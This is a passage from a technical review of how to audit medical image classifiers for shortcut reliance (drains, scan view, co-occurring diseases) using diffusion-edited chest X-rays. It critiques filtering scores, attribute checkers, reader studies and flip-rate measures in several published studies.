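Here Δ*I* is the embedding of the edited image minus that of the original, and Δ*T* is the embedding of the new text minus that of the old. A score of 1 means the image and text moved in the same direction, and 0 means the two changes were unrelated. For example, if an embedding had only two numbers and the new prompt moved the text by (0.4, −0.2), an edit that moved the image by (0.3, 0.1) would score 0.71, and one that moved it by (0.1, 0.3) would score −0.14.

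Pérez-García and colleagues discarded every edit that scored below 0.2. The score can also help identify scans that never matched their original text, and it takes very little computation, even for thousands of images. However, the cut-off is fairly arbitrary. Pérez-García and colleagues took it from LANCE, which used a different scoring model on photographs, and Kumar and colleagues used 0.1 for PRISM. An auditor should look at some images just above and below a possible cut-off before choosing it, and report how many edits it removed.

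The score depends only on the direction of the change, so a very faint edit can pass. Pérez-García and colleagues also warn that the score is unsuited to detecting the artefacts they saw with LANCE and DiffEdit, and that the scoring model, BioViL-T, may itself be biased. If BioViL-T associates drains with pneumothorax, an edit meant to remove only the pneumothorax might score higher if it wrongly removed the drain too. Bad edits would then be more likely to pass the filter. RadEdit's generator also uses BioViL-T's text encoder to interpret prompts, so the score isn't an independent check on that interpretation.

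### Attribute checkers and their circularity

An attribute checker tests for something more specific, such as whether the edited X-ray still shows a pneumothorax. But most checkers are classifiers trained on hospital data, so they can learn the same shortcuts as the classifier being tested. A checker that relies on the presence of a drain to detect pneumothorax would approve an edit that erased only the drain and reject a correct edit that removed only the trapped air.

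Monteiro and colleagues measured this effect with their coloured digits. Checkers trained on digits with random colours recognised 99.2% of the digits in a test set where colour and digit were unrelated. Accuracy fell to 90.7% when the colour usually depended on the digit in training. Resampling the training data to break the link raised it to 96.7%, which was possible because 1% of the training digits had a random colour and so included some of the rare combinations. The ranking of the generators was nearly the same with the weaker checkers as with the good ones.

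Xing and colleagues used separate effusion checkers for AP and PA images to limit this problem, because a checker trained on only one view can't learn to treat the view as a sign of fluid. For most edits, they chose the checker based on the view the edited image appeared to show, in case the generator had accidentally changed it. No patient appeared in both the checkers' training data and the images used to evaluate the generator.

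Xing and colleagues also scored the edited images with six publicly available models, whose AUCs for detecting an effusion ranged from 0.756 to 0.864. The models ranked the generators in largely the same order (an average Kendall's τ of 0.949, where 1 is perfect agreement), but gave different estimates of how often the edits worked. For the same RadCF images, the success rate ranged from 32% to 47%, compared with 66% when measured with the team's own checkers. The team advises treating any single success rate as relative to the model that measured it.

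All six models ranked the same generator first, but this agreement is also only partly reassuring. That generator was fine-tuned against classifiers and often changed the patient's apparent sex as well. Six models trained on similar hospital data could also share a shortcut. Separating the views doesn't solve the problem of drains, which doctors use to treat effusions.

An auditor can reduce the circularity by testing the checker on real scans with unusual combinations, such as a drain without a pneumothorax. Even if there are too few of these scans to train on, there may be enough to show that a checker is unreliable. For some features, a program with a fixed rule can replace the trained checker. For example, a program can measure the width of the heart relative to the chest, although it still has to find the edges of the heart correctly.

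### Designing a reader study

Doctors who examine the edited images can notice problems that nobody has built a checker for. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, ran an unusually careful study of this kind on fundus photographs, which show the back of the eye, and OCT scans, which show a cross-section of the retina.

Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers saw three images at a time, two real and one edited, and had to pick out the edited one. All three showed the same diagnosis, so the diagnosis couldn't help them identify it. The images disappeared after 20 seconds. Random guessing would be correct in 33.3% of the trials.

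For fundus photographs edited with the team's diffusion method, the ophthalmologists were right 36.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 41.1%). Half of the trials used an older editing method, and on those they were right about 90% of the time. This control shows that they were paying attention and could spot a poor edit. The 36.3% rate doesn't prove that every diffusion-edited photograph passed as real. If the ophthalmologists recognised some edits and guessed on the rest, a rate of 41.1%, the top of the interval, would mean that they recognised about 12% of them.

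The OCT scans were easier to tell apart. The ophthalmologists did better than chance for all four diagnoses, and picked out 66.7% of the diseased scans that the generator had edited to look healthy, which by the same arithmetic means they recognised about half of them. The generator had filled the cavities in the retina with plausible tissue but hadn't restored the normal thickness of the layers. Healthy edits were also easier to spot among the fundus photographs, possibly because the generator smoothed the image where it removed lesions. Shortcut audits often remove features from images, so this weakness is worth checking for.

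A second test checked whether the edits were medically meaningful. Five ophthalmologists graded 20 real and 20 edited fundus photographs for diabetic eye disease, and were right on 81% of the real ones and 78% of the edited ones. The difference wasn't significant, but the study was small, and its confidence interval is compatible with an accuracy of about 64% to 88% on the edited photographs. The team had also chosen edited photographs that more than five readers had taken for real in the first test, so the result applies to its most convincing edits. Three of the paper's authors were among the readers in the study.

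For a shortcut audit, the main gap in this design is that readers never saw an edited image beside its original. An edit could move a blood vessel or erase a camera mark and still look entirely real. An auditor could adapt the design as follows:

1. Draw the edited scans at random from those the audit will use, after any automatic filtering.
2. Mix in real scans, along with scans that went through the generator unaltered. Put them all in random order, and don't tell the readers how many of each there are.
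3. Ask whether each scan looks real and which findings it shows.
4. In a separate session, show each original beside its edited version and ask what changed. The list of possible answers should include devices, text, contrast and other diseases (Cooke and colleagues' radiologists noted other diseases in 20 of 800 edited scans). Include some pairs in which the second scan is an unaltered pass, to find out how often readers report changes that aren't there.
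5. Use several readers who work independently and had no part in building the generator. Report each reader's results and a measure of agreement such as Fleiss' kappa.

The auditor should re-examine images on which the radiologists disagree, because the average will look good even if one in five notices that the drain has become fainter.

### Changes that only a classifier can detect

Classifiers sometimes respond strongly to changes that readers can't see and therefore can't report. Adversarial examples are deliberately designed to exploit this. They are closely related to counterfactual explanations. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) describes the smallest alteration that flips a classifier's decision as essentially "a counterfactual by a different name".

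The risk is greatest when the classifier under audit steers the generator. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) notes that attacks on ordinary classifiers produce imperceptible noise, while attacks on classifiers trained to resist them produce visible, meaningful changes. When Ilanchezian and colleagues used an ordinary classifier to steer their generator from healthy to diseased, the added lesions were hardly noticeable. They got clear lesions by combining its gradients with those of a resistant classifier. This works well for producing realistic images, but in an audit some of the visible changes might reflect features the resistant classifier uses.

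A generator guided only by text or masks gets no feedback from the classifier being tested, so it can't learn to fool that classifier. It can still leave unintended artifacts. For example, an autoencoder might smooth away the fine noise of a particular scanner. If the classifier relies on that noise, its score will change regardless of the intended edit.

Measures of distance between images don't guard against adversarial-like changes, because smaller changes get better scores. In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021), tiny changes of this kind scored better than real counterfactuals on some common measures. The paper proposes alternatives, including the oracle score, which is the share of edited images that a second classifier puts in the same class as the first one does. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) used a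 committee of classifiers for this and called it a cheap but imperfect substitute for experts.

The oracle score can mislead in a shortcut audit. If an edit removes only the drain, a classifier that relies on drains should change its prediction and a sound one shouldn't, so disagreement between them may be the result the auditor is looking for. It is safer to use an attribute checker to test whether the drain is gone. An edit can fool the checker too, but noise that affects one network won't necessarily affect another.

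The unaltered-image test is the best defence against accidental traces, as long as the auditor runs it with the classifier being audited. The auditor can then compare each edited scan with the version that went through the generator unaltered, instead of with the original, so traces common to both largely cancel out. DeGrave and colleagues' dermatologists were protected in the same way because they compared two generated versions of each photograph.

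This still leaves traces that appear only when the prompt changes. With a mask-based method, the auditor can make a sham edit of similar size in an unimportant part of the scan, using the same guidance weight. If the score changes as much as with the real edit, the target feature probably isn't the cause. A control classifier believed not to use the shortcut can help in the same way, but it won't reveal a trace that affects only the classifier under audit.

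## Measuring how far the classifier relies on the feature

Once the edited images have passed these checks, the auditor runs the classifier on every scan before and after the edit and summarises the differences. The same scores can look worrying by one measure and harmless by another.

### Score changes, flips and accuracy

Audits mostly use four measures. In these definitions, *f*(*x*) is the classifier's score for a scan and *f*(*x*′) is its score for the edited version.

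- The mean change is the average of *f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*) over all the scans. A negative value means that the edit lowered the scores.
- The mean absolute change is the average of |*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)|, which ignores the direction.
- The flip rate is the share of scans whose predicted class changes because the score crosses the decision threshold.
- Accuracy on the edited test set is the share of edited scans whose predicted class matches the label they should have after the edit.

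In this invented example, an auditor removes the drain from five X-rays. The threshold is 0.50, and the correct diagnosis stays the same.

| X-ray | Pneumothorax | Score before | Score after | Change | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.35 | No |
| B | Yes | 0.90 | 0.55 | −0.35 | No |
| C | Yes | 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.10 | Yes |
| D | No | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.05 | Yes |
| E | No | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 | No |

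The mean change is −0.15, the mean absolute change is 0.19 and the flip rate is 40%. Accuracy is 80% both before and after the edit, because the prediction for C becomes wrong and the prediction for D becomes right. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would miss the drain's effect.

The flip rate depends heavily on the threshold. It misses A and B, where the score moved most, and counts D, where the score moved by only 0.05. The mean change can hide a real effect if some scores rise and others fall. The mean absolute change stays above zero even for a classifier that ignores the feature, because small random disturbances from the generator never cancel out. Both averages also depend on how the classifier's scores are distributed, which makes them hard to compare between classifiers. Cooke and colleagues use percentiles instead, as the next section explains.

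Collateral changes can inflate any of these measures. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025), a generator edits photographs of faces to change a classifier's decision about whether the person is smiling, and one setting controls how strictly it preserves unrelated features. Stricter settings flipped fewer decisions, which suggests that changes to unrelated features had caused many of the flips. Adversarial noise can also cause flips. *SCE-LITE-HQ* checks for this by reporting the share of flips that also occur in a second, smoothed classifier. Like the oracle score, this check suits a shortcut audit only if the second classifier shares the suspected shortcut.

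Papers on counterfactual explanations usually treat a high flip rate as good, because the generator succeeded in changing the classifier's decision. In an audit, a high flip rate is bad if the edit removed the shortcut, but good if it removed only the disease.

### Removing the disease and keeping the shortcut

In two tests, Pérez-García and colleagues used RadEdit to remove the disease from images. Each test compared a deliberately biased classifier with a *control classifier* trained in a way that should make the shortcut less useful.

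The COVID-19 test recreates the shortcut from the 2021 audit by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee. The biased classifier was trained on positive X-rays from the BIMCV collection and negative ones from MIMIC-CXR. The control was trained on positive and negative X-rays, all from BIMCV. The team then removed the signs of COVID-19 from BIMCV images and kept everything outside the diseased areas, including the side markers. This produced 2,774 edited images, all of which should be classified as negative.

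For the drain test, the biased classifier was trained on CANDID-PTX, where nearly every image with a drain also shows a pneumothorax. The control was trained on a different collection, SIIM-ACR, to outline the pneumothorax as well as report its presence. The team removed the pneumothorax from CANDID-PTX images and kept the drain, which gave 629 edited images, again all negative for pneumothorax.

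| Test | Classifier | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 signs removed, hospital signs kept | Biased | 99.1% (± 0.2) | 5.5% (± 2.1) |
| COVID-19 signs removed, hospital signs kept | Control | 74.4% (± 3.0) | 76.0% (± 7.7) |
| Pneumothorax removed, drain kept | Biased | 93.3% (± 0.6) | 17.9% (± 3.7) |
| Pneumothorax removed, drain kept | Control | 93.7% (± 1.3) | 81.7% (± 7.1) |

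The figures are averages over five training runs, with standard deviations in brackets. The biased COVID-19 classifier appeared to perform far better than its control on real images, but it still classified 94.5% of the edited images as COVID-19.

The team also tested models that outline the lungs by adding diseases and pacemakers to healthy X-rays. Adding pacemakers lowered the overlap score from 97.4 to 85.0 out of 100 for a model trained mainly on healthy patients, and from 95.5 to 87.3 for a control trained on more varied patients.

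### What the control classifier rules out

Flawed edits could explain only part of these results. The edits might have left traces of disease or added a flaw that classifiers mistake for disease, but the control wrongly reported COVID-19 in only 24% of the same edited images. Even if bad edits caused all of those errors, and also caused the biased classifier's errors on the same images, they would leave about 70 percentage points of the biased classifier's error rate unexplained. The same calculation for the drain test leaves about 64 points.

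The COVID-19 control also helps test whether memorisation explains the result. The test split contained only 384 positive BIMCV images, so most of the 2,774 edited images must come from training or validation scans, unless the team edited some scans more than once. The biased classifier might have memorised the training scans as positive. But the control presumably trained on the same positive scans and still classified 76% of the edited versions correctly, so memorisation is unlikely to be the main cause. The drain test lacks this check. If its edited images also came from training scans, the biased classifier had seen the originals, but the control, trained on SIIM-ACR, had not.

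The controls also differ from the biased classifiers in more than their use of the shortcut. In the drain test, the two had different training data, architectures and tasks, any of which could make one less sensitive to edited images. A better control would have the same architecture and be trained on data from the same hospital, with drains equally common in both classes. That is often impossible because too few images have the less common combinations of feature and class, which is also why the audit is needed.

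The tests also show what the biased classifiers ignore more clearly than what they use. The COVID-19 classifier hardly responded when the signs of disease disappeared, so it must have relied on something else in the image, which could be the side marker, the field of view or the contrast. The drain classifier may likewise have relied partly on other things that tend to accompany treatment, although the drain is the most plausible explanation, particularly since earlier work found the same weakness on real images. An auditor could confirm this by making the opposite edit, removing the drain and leaving the pneumothorax.

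### The control's own 12-point drop

The control's accuracy in the drain test fell 12 points, from 93.7% to 81.7%. Pérez-García and colleagues attribute this to a mild remaining reliance on drains. That may well be right, but incomplete edits could also contribute. If the generator left a faint edge of collapsed lung in some images, a good classifier would detect a pneumothorax, and the test would count that as an error. Artefacts could have a similar effect.

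The control probably did get worse, but the estimated drop of 12 points is imprecise too. With a standard deviation of 7.1 points over five runs, a rough 95% confidence interval for the drop extends from about 3 to 21 points.

The comparison has another weakness, because the real test set contains both positive and negative images and the edited set contains only negatives. Accuracy on a mixed set is

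accuracy = *π* · sensitivity + (1 − *π*) · specificity

where *π* is the share of images with the disease, sensitivity is the share of those that the classifier gets right, and specificity is the share of disease-free images that it gets right. On a set with only negatives, accuracy is the same as specificity. A useless classifier that always answered "negative" would score 100%.

This difference probably explains little of the drop for the drain control. It could explain the whole drop only if at least 66% of the real test images showed a pneumothorax, which is unlikely in a general collection of chest X-rays.

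The COVID-19 control is more of a concern. The team takes the similar accuracies on the real test set (74.4%) and the edited images (76.0%) as evidence of good edits. But the real test set had 384 positive and 500 negative images, and many combinations of sensitivity and specificity would give 74.4%. If the classifier was right on 75% of positives and 74% of negatives, the edited images were about as easy as real negatives. If it was right on 48% of positives and 95% of negatives, its accuracy was 19 points lower on the edited images than on real negatives, and the similar totals hid the drop.

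The biased COVID-19 classifier was 99.1% accurate on the mixed set, so it must have classified at least 98% of the real negatives correctly. The mix of images therefore can't explain the main finding, the fall to 5.5%. For smaller effects, an auditor should compare the edited negatives with real negatives, preferably from the same hospital.

For the COVID-19 test, the team had 1,914 real negative images from BIMCV, which it used to train and validate the control but not for testing. The biased classifier hadn't trained on any of them, so running it on these images would have directly tested, without a generator, whether it classified every BIMCV image as positive.

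### Removing or adding the shortcut

Weng and colleagues edited the shortcut instead of the disease. Their method, FastDiME, which they presented at a conference in 2024, can remove a pacemaker or drain or add one. It needs a second classifier that recognises the device, separate from the one under audit. To remove a pacemaker, it works as follows:

1. Add noise to the X-ray, up to step 160 of 400.
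2. At each step back, estimate what the clean image would look like.
3. Calculate which changes to that estimate would make the device classifier less confident that there is a pacemaker. Push the image in that direction, with a penalty for moving away from the original.
4. From the halfway point onwards, mark the pixels where the estimate clearly differs from the original, and widen the marked area slightly. Outside it, put back the original, with the amount of noise that belongs to that step.

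The last step is called self-optimised masking. Nobody has to draw the mask, and it can change between steps. Masking starts halfway through because the early estimates are too blurred to compare with the original. Using a single estimate in the second step also saves time. An older method, DiME, ran a complete denoising process at every step and took 12 hours for 1,000 photographs of faces, while FastDiME took 46 minutes.

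On chest X-rays with pacemakers, the mask reduced the average pixel change from 0.108 to 0.090, and the edit still affected the device classifier almost as much. The mask offers less protection than a hand-drawn keep mask because the program marks whatever the generator has changed most, so a large collateral change can end up inside it. To reduce this risk, the team trained the device classifier only on images of diseased patients, so that it couldn't use the disease as a clue to the device.

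To test whether the method could measure reliance on the shortcut, Weng and colleagues trained classifiers with different amounts of bias. In the most biased training sets, all the diseased images and none of the healthy ones had the shortcut. In the intermediate sets, 75% of the diseased images and 25% of the healthy ones had it, and in the balanced sets, 50% of each did. The team then took real test images in which disease and shortcut were unrelated, removed the shortcut from those that had it and added it to those that didn't.

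| Diagnosis and shortcut | Diseased training images with the shortcut | Mean absolute change | Mean change after removal | Mean change after addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.36 | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| | 75% | 0.15 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| | 50% | 0.12 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Pneumothorax, chest drain | 100% | 0.13 | −0.04 | +0.22 |
| | 75% | 0.07 | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.03 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
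| Malignant skin lesion, ruler | 100% | 0.19 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| | 75% | 0.10 | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| | 50% | 0.09 | +0.04 | +0.03 |

The mean absolute change rises with the bias in all three cases, and the team found the same trend with two other network architectures. Tests on real images supported the result. For example, the most biased pacemaker classifier had an AUC of 0.98 on images with the same bias as its training set, but 0.58 on the balanced test set.

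The table also shows why an auditor should report the signed change. The mean absolute change for the pacemaker is similar with balanced training (0.12) and intermediate bias (0.15). After removal, the signed change is +0.01 for the balanced classifier and −0.14 for the intermediate one, so most of the balanced classifier's 0.12 consists of rises and falls that cancel out.

The drain results are harder to interpret. In the most biased training set, a drain was a perfect sign of pneumothorax, yet removing drains lowered the average score by only 0.04, while adding them raised it by 0.22. An auditor who tested only removal might have concluded that the classifier barely used drains, even though its AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.65 on the balanced images.

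The most likely explanation is that many of the removals were incomplete. In a separate test on images that contained the shortcut, the edits changed the device classifier's confidence by an average of 0.76 for pacemakers but only 0.22 for drains. Weng and colleagues note that steering stops once the guiding classifier's prediction flips, which can happen before the feature has visibly gone. The drain labels may have added to the problem, since a network had predicted many of them. A small change in score is weak evidence of low reliance unless the auditor has confirmed that the feature is gone. Adding the feature to images without it, as well as removing it, also helps.

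An auditor who changes the shortcut doesn't need to know the diagnosis, because the change shouldn't affect the score whether or not the patient is ill. The test can therefore use scans from a new hospital before anyone has labelled them for the disease.

### Raising the bias in ten steps

Xing and colleagues used RadCF for a finer version of this experiment, with the X-ray view (PA or AP) as a shortcut that affects the whole image. They trained effusion classifiers at ten levels of bias, using 4,945 to 5,904 NIH X-rays per level. In the least biased set, 17.9% of PA images and 9.9% of AP images showed an effusion, compared with 81.0% and 0.6% in the most biased set. They then changed the view of each test image and counted how often the effusion prediction flipped.

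The flip rate rose from 11% at the lowest level of bias to 47% at the highest. The paper calls the rise monotonic, but the rank correlation between bias and flip rate was 0.94, not 1, so a few levels were probably slightly out of order. Over the same ten levels, the AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84.

Xing and colleagues conclude that the edited images reveal a shortcut that standard accuracy measures miss. This is mostly convincing. The AUC did fall gradually as the bias increased, so someone comparing all ten classifiers would have noticed that something was wrong, but someone with only one would have seen an unremarkable AUC and had no reason to suspect the view.

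As a check, the team mirrored, slightly distorted or recoloured the original images without changing the view. The flip rate for these images stayed roughly flat as the bias rose, so the more biased classifiers weren't just more sensitive to any disturbance. These altered images didn't pass through the generator, so they can't show whether RadCF leaves traces of its own. But the team used the same generator at every level of bias, and a constant fault in its images is unlikely to have caused the steady rise in the flip rate for generated images.

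### What the 11% floor means

The experiment doesn't show that the flip rate of 11% at the lowest level is all noise and that the other 36 points are all due to reliance on the view.

Part of the 11% may come from the classifier responding correctly to faulty edits. In the paper's main comparison, the attribute checkers judged the effusion unchanged in only about 73% of view edits. If the other 27% really added or removed fluid, a perfect effusion classifier would have a flip rate of 27% without using the view. The true share is probably lower, since the checkers make mistakes and the view edits also switched the checker. But even if the edits altered the effusion in only 11% of images, that would explain the floor.

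Another result in the paper suggests that the edits disturb the signs of effusion. In a related experiment, the classifiers at the lowest level of bias had an AUC of 0.841 on the original images and 0.748 on the edited ones. If the edits had changed only the view, and the classifiers had ignored it, the two figures should have been nearly equal.

Real reliance on the view could also contribute to the floor. Effusions were almost twice as common in the PA images of the "unbiased" training set as in its AP images, so the view could help even these classifiers predict effusions. The flip rate might also understate their reliance. Only 13% of the training images showed an effusion, so most scores were probably well below the threshold of 0.5 and could rise substantially without crossing it.

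Subtracting 11% from 47% doesn't reliably remove the effect of faulty edits, because that effect may change as the bias rises. A heavily biased classifier relies less on the fluid, so accidental changes to the fluid should cause fewer flips. The rise across the ten levels is therefore good evidence that the method detects reliance on the view, but neither 47% nor 36% measures that reliance exactly.

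The figures also vary between experiments. When Xing and colleagues trained comparable classifiers as the starting point for their retraining study (covered in a later section), the flip rates were 7.0% at the lowest level of bias and 59.3% at the highest. The second figure had a standard deviation of 19.7 points across five training runs. An auditor who measured 20% for a new classifier could reasonably say it was above the floor, but could not infer a precise level of bias from it.

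### A procedure for the measurement

The following steps assume that the edited images have already passed the checks in the previous section.

1. **Measure a baseline.** Report the flip rate and both kinds of score change for scans that went through the generator unaltered, and for any sham edits, beside the results for the real edit.
2. **Run a control classifier on the same edited images.** Choose one that resembles the audited classifier as closely as possible apart from the shortcut, and report its errors separately for positive and negative images. If the control also gets worse, look at the images on which it failed before blaming the shortcut.
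3. **Make a dose series.** The auditor can't change the bias of the classifier under audit, but can train several stand-ins with increasing bias and test them with the same edits. If the measure doesn't rise with the bias, it isn't suitable for the audit. Raising the guidance weight is a poor substitute, because Xia and colleagues found that a higher weight can also exaggerate features that nobody asked to change.
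4. **Calculate a confidence interval.** For a flip rate *p* measured on *n* scans, the usual 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A flip rate of 11% has an interval of about 9% to 13% with 1,000 scans, and 5% to 17% with 100. If some patients have several scans, resample whole patients instead of using this formula. To compare two classifiers on the same scans, calculate an interval for the difference. *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* (2026) shows why this matters. Training meant to make a report-writing model rely more on the images raised its flip rate from 0.225 to 0.273, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.022 to 0.119. The paper therefore treats the rise only as supporting evidence.
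5. **Check the result on real images wherever some exist.** Even a few can help. If a classifier wrongly reported a pneumothorax in 13 of the 16 CANDID-PTX test images that show only a drain, the 95% interval for its error rate would be about 57% to 93%. Larger collections may contain more of these images. Fel and colleagues, for example, used a public version of CheXpert with labels for both pneumothorax and drains. A detector produced the drain labels, so someone should look at the selected images before relying on them.

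If the edited and real images give different results, the auditor should usually give more weight to the results from real images, as long as there are enough of these images and their labels are sound. But patients with a drain and no pneumothorax may also differ from other patients in ways that affect the classifier, so the auditor should investigate why the results differ before discarding either.

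## A full audit examined: four chest X-ray models

Cooke and colleagues used their image editor, RoentMod, to test whether classifiers treat one disease as a sign of another. This shortcut is less obvious than drains, side markers or X-ray views, which are easy to tell apart from the diseases they accompany. They edited normal chest X-rays to show a single disease and measured how four publicly available models' scores changed for that disease and five others. The study first appeared as a preprint in September 2025. The version published in *npj Digital Medicine* in March 2026 adds a second reader study, a check with heat maps and a filter for unrealistic edits.

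### An editor assembled from existing parts

*RoentGen*, by Bluethgen, Delbrouck and colleagues, describes the text-to-image generator that RoentMod uses, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on MIMIC-CXR. To edit real scans, Cooke's team put RoentGen's text encoder and denoising network into Stable Diffusion's standard image-to-image pipeline, along with the ordinary Stable Diffusion autoencoder. The pipeline uses the SDEdit method to edit a scan according to a prompt such as "edema". This required no further training, and an edit takes less than two seconds on a consumer graphics card. RoentMod doesn't use a mask to limit the edit to one area, so a prompt for edema can also change the heart.

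A radiologist chose the guidance weight and strength by comparing edits of five X-rays. The paper gives the guidance weight as 0.4 and the strength as 4, which must be the wrong way round. According to Hugging Face's *Image-to-image*, the documentation for this pipeline, strength has to be between 0 and 1, and guidance has an effect only above 1. The team had also tried guidance weights from 1.5 to 10, a range that excludes 0.4. Repeating the audit therefore requires a strength of 0.4 and a guidance weight of 4.

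### What the readers found

The team took 100 MIMIC-CXR scans with no documented disease and made eight edited versions of each, one per disease. A radiologist and a radiology resident each examined 400 of the 800 edited scans without knowing the prompts. For every scan, they recorded whether each of the eight diseases was present, absent or uncertain.

| Requested disease | Readers found it in |
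|---|---|
| Hernia (usually part of the stomach pushed up into the chest) | 99% |
| Lung mass | 99% |
| Edema | 97% |
| Pleural effusion | 93% |
| Cardiomegaly | 92% |
| Pneumonia | 89% |
| Emphysema (damaged, over-inflated lungs) | 76% |
| Lung nodules (small round spots) | 70% |

The team dropped emphysema and nodules from the audit, partly because of these lower rates and partly because the readers' results for them were inconsistent.

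For 745 of the 800 scans (93%), the readers' notes gave no sign that the image looked artificial. This is weaker evidence of realism than it sounds, because the readers were not asked about realism directly, and a scan apparently counted as realistic unless a reader commented otherwise. All the scans were edited, so we also can't tell how often the readers would have criticised a real one.

The second study mixed 504 edited scans with 504 real ones, and 487 of the edited scans (97%) passed as realistic. The main text doesn't give the figure for the real scans. ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which only 7 of 17 radiologists noticed, without being told, that a set of X-rays included synthetic ones. Once told, they were 70% accurate on a set that included RoentGen images. The clues included uniform grain, which a classifier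 might also detect.

The readers' disease labels revealed a more serious problem for the audit. The readers found an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) in 92% of the scans prompted for edema, and in 35 to 50% of the scans for each of the other diseases. They found edema in 46% of the scans prompted for cardiomegaly. This link makes medical sense, because a failing heart often causes fluid to build up in the lungs, but there is no similar reason for an enlarged heart to appear so often with a hernia or a lung mass. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that cardiomegaly often appeared whatever the prompt.

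RoentMod probably learned some of this from its training data. About 21% of the adult frontal scans in MIMIC-CXR have a cardiomegaly label, and naming any disease in the prompt may make the image look more like scans of sicker patients in general.

The team's other checks don't establish how much else the edits changed. To test whether an edited scan still resembled the original patient, they used three image-recognition networks to measure the distance between the edited and original images. They compared it with the distance to real follow-up scans of patients who had developed the disease within two years. The edited scans were closer to the originals than the follow-up scans were according to one network, further away according to another, and about equally close for most diseases according to the third. The comparison is also lenient, because a real follow-up scan includes everything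 else that changed between the visits.

The paper also reports that pixel brightness changed only in the region where each added disease normally appears. This is hard to reconcile with the enlarged hearts, unless the analysis averaged over many scans or was too coarse to show them.

### Four models and six diseases

The audit used seven scans per patient: the normal original and six edited versions, each with one requested disease. The team removed edits that the readers had called unrealistic or that showed a disease outside the original eight. Edits with an unrequested enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) stayed in because it was one of the eight.

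To compare the models, the team converted every score to a percentile of the same model's scores on the whole dataset. If a normal scan's pneumonia score is at the 30th percentile and the edited version's is at the 75th, the rise is 45 percentile points. For each model, the team put the median rise for each combination of added disease and predicted disease in a six-by-six table. A model that responds only to the disease it is scoring should show large rises on the diagonal, where the two diseases match, and little rise elsewhere.

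None of the models behaved like this. Two of them, ElixrB and Ark+, are foundation models, trained on very large datasets and usable for many purposes. The other two come from TorchXRayVision, a public software library.

| Model | Training images | Response to diseases other than the one being scored |
|---|---|---|
| TorchXRayVision (All) | NIH, MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and PadChest | Strong changes in all scores after adding a mass, effusion, cardiomegaly or edema |
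| TorchXRayVision (NIH) | NIH only | Weaker evidence of shortcuts |
| ElixrB | MIMIC-CXR and private collections from India and Illinois | Strong changes throughout, with 58 to 75 points for the pneumonia and edema scores |
| Ark+ | Six public collections, including MIMIC-CXR and NIH | The weakest overall, but a lung mass raised all scores by 20 to 58 points |

The paper's wording for the last two models ("from 58 to 75%") reads more naturally as a range of rises, because each pair of figures covers several diseases. It could also describe a rise from the 58th percentile to the 75th. The team found similar results when they started from normal NIH scans.

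The percentile scale can make a trivial change look large. Only about 0.3% of the NIH scans have a hernia label, so a reasonable model gives nearly every scan a hernia score close to zero. A rise in score from 0.01 to 0.03 might move a scan past 40% of the dataset without affecting any decision. Flip rates at each model's usual threshold would have shown how often the rises matter in practice.

The model trained only on NIH images is an exception. It is the only one of the four that never trained on MIMIC-CXR, the collection from which RoentMod learned what disease looks like. It may not have learned the associations between diseases in that collection, or it may be less sensitive to the way RoentMod renders disease. It is also a weaker detector, with an AUC for edema on MIMIC-CXR of 0.682, compared with 0.829 for Ark+, so one would expect it to respond less in general.

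### How much of the rise could be correct detection

If an edit meant to add edema also enlarges the heart, a model is right to raise its cardiomegaly score. This increase is the collateral term in the earlier formula for an observed change, and its size can be estimated from the readers' labels.

In the Ark+ table, adding a lung mass raises the cardiomegaly score by between 20 and 58 points. The readers saw an enlarged heart in 35 to 50% of these edited scans. If the true rate is 40%, and a perfect cardiomegaly classifier raises its score by 70 points for those scans and leaves it unchanged for the rest, the average rise is 28 points, which is within the reported range.

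But the paper reports medians, and with 60 scans unchanged and 40 raised by 70 points, the median rise is zero. Real scores also shift a little for no medical reason. If the changes in the other 60 scans follow a bell curve around zero, with the middle half spanning 20 points, the median rise is about 14 points. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

| Edits with an enlarged heart | Average rise | Median rise if the other scans don't change | Median rise if the other scans vary |
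|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 25 points | 0 | 11 points |
| 40% | 28 points | 0 | 14 points |
| 45% | 32 points | 0 | 20 points |
| 92% | 64 points | 70 points | 70 points |

At a rate of 40%, correct detection could therefore account for about 14 points of the rise, which is 70% of it if the cell's true value is 20 points and about a quarter if it is 58. For edema, where the rate was 92%, correct detection could account for all of the rise in the cardiomegaly score. That cell is therefore not evidence of a shortcut, and a score that stayed low there would be wrong.

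Correct detection could explain a larger share for two reasons. First, a rate of 40% measured on 100 scans has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 50%, and at 50% the median in this example could be anywhere up to 70 points. Second, heart size varies continuously, but the readers gave a yes-or-no answer. If RoentMod slightly enlarged most of the hearts that readers still called normal, a good classifier's score should rise for those scans too.

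The hernia score is harder to explain this way. Adding a lung mass raised all of Ark+'s scores by at least 20 points, and the readers' results don't suggest that hernias often appeared unprompted. The rise in the hernia score is better evidence for the paper's conclusion than any cell involving the heart, although the percentile scale may exaggerate it.

Cooke and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In a supplementary analysis, they compared the models' predicted probabilities with the rates at which readers had found each disease in the edited scans. This is the right comparison, but they used the median probability. If 40% of scans show an enlarged heart, a perfect classifier's average probability is 0.40 and its median is 0, so a median that matches the readers' rate doesn't show that a model is sound. The comparison also assumes that a probability of 0.40 means the same thing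 for every model, but the team had switched to percentiles because it doesn't.

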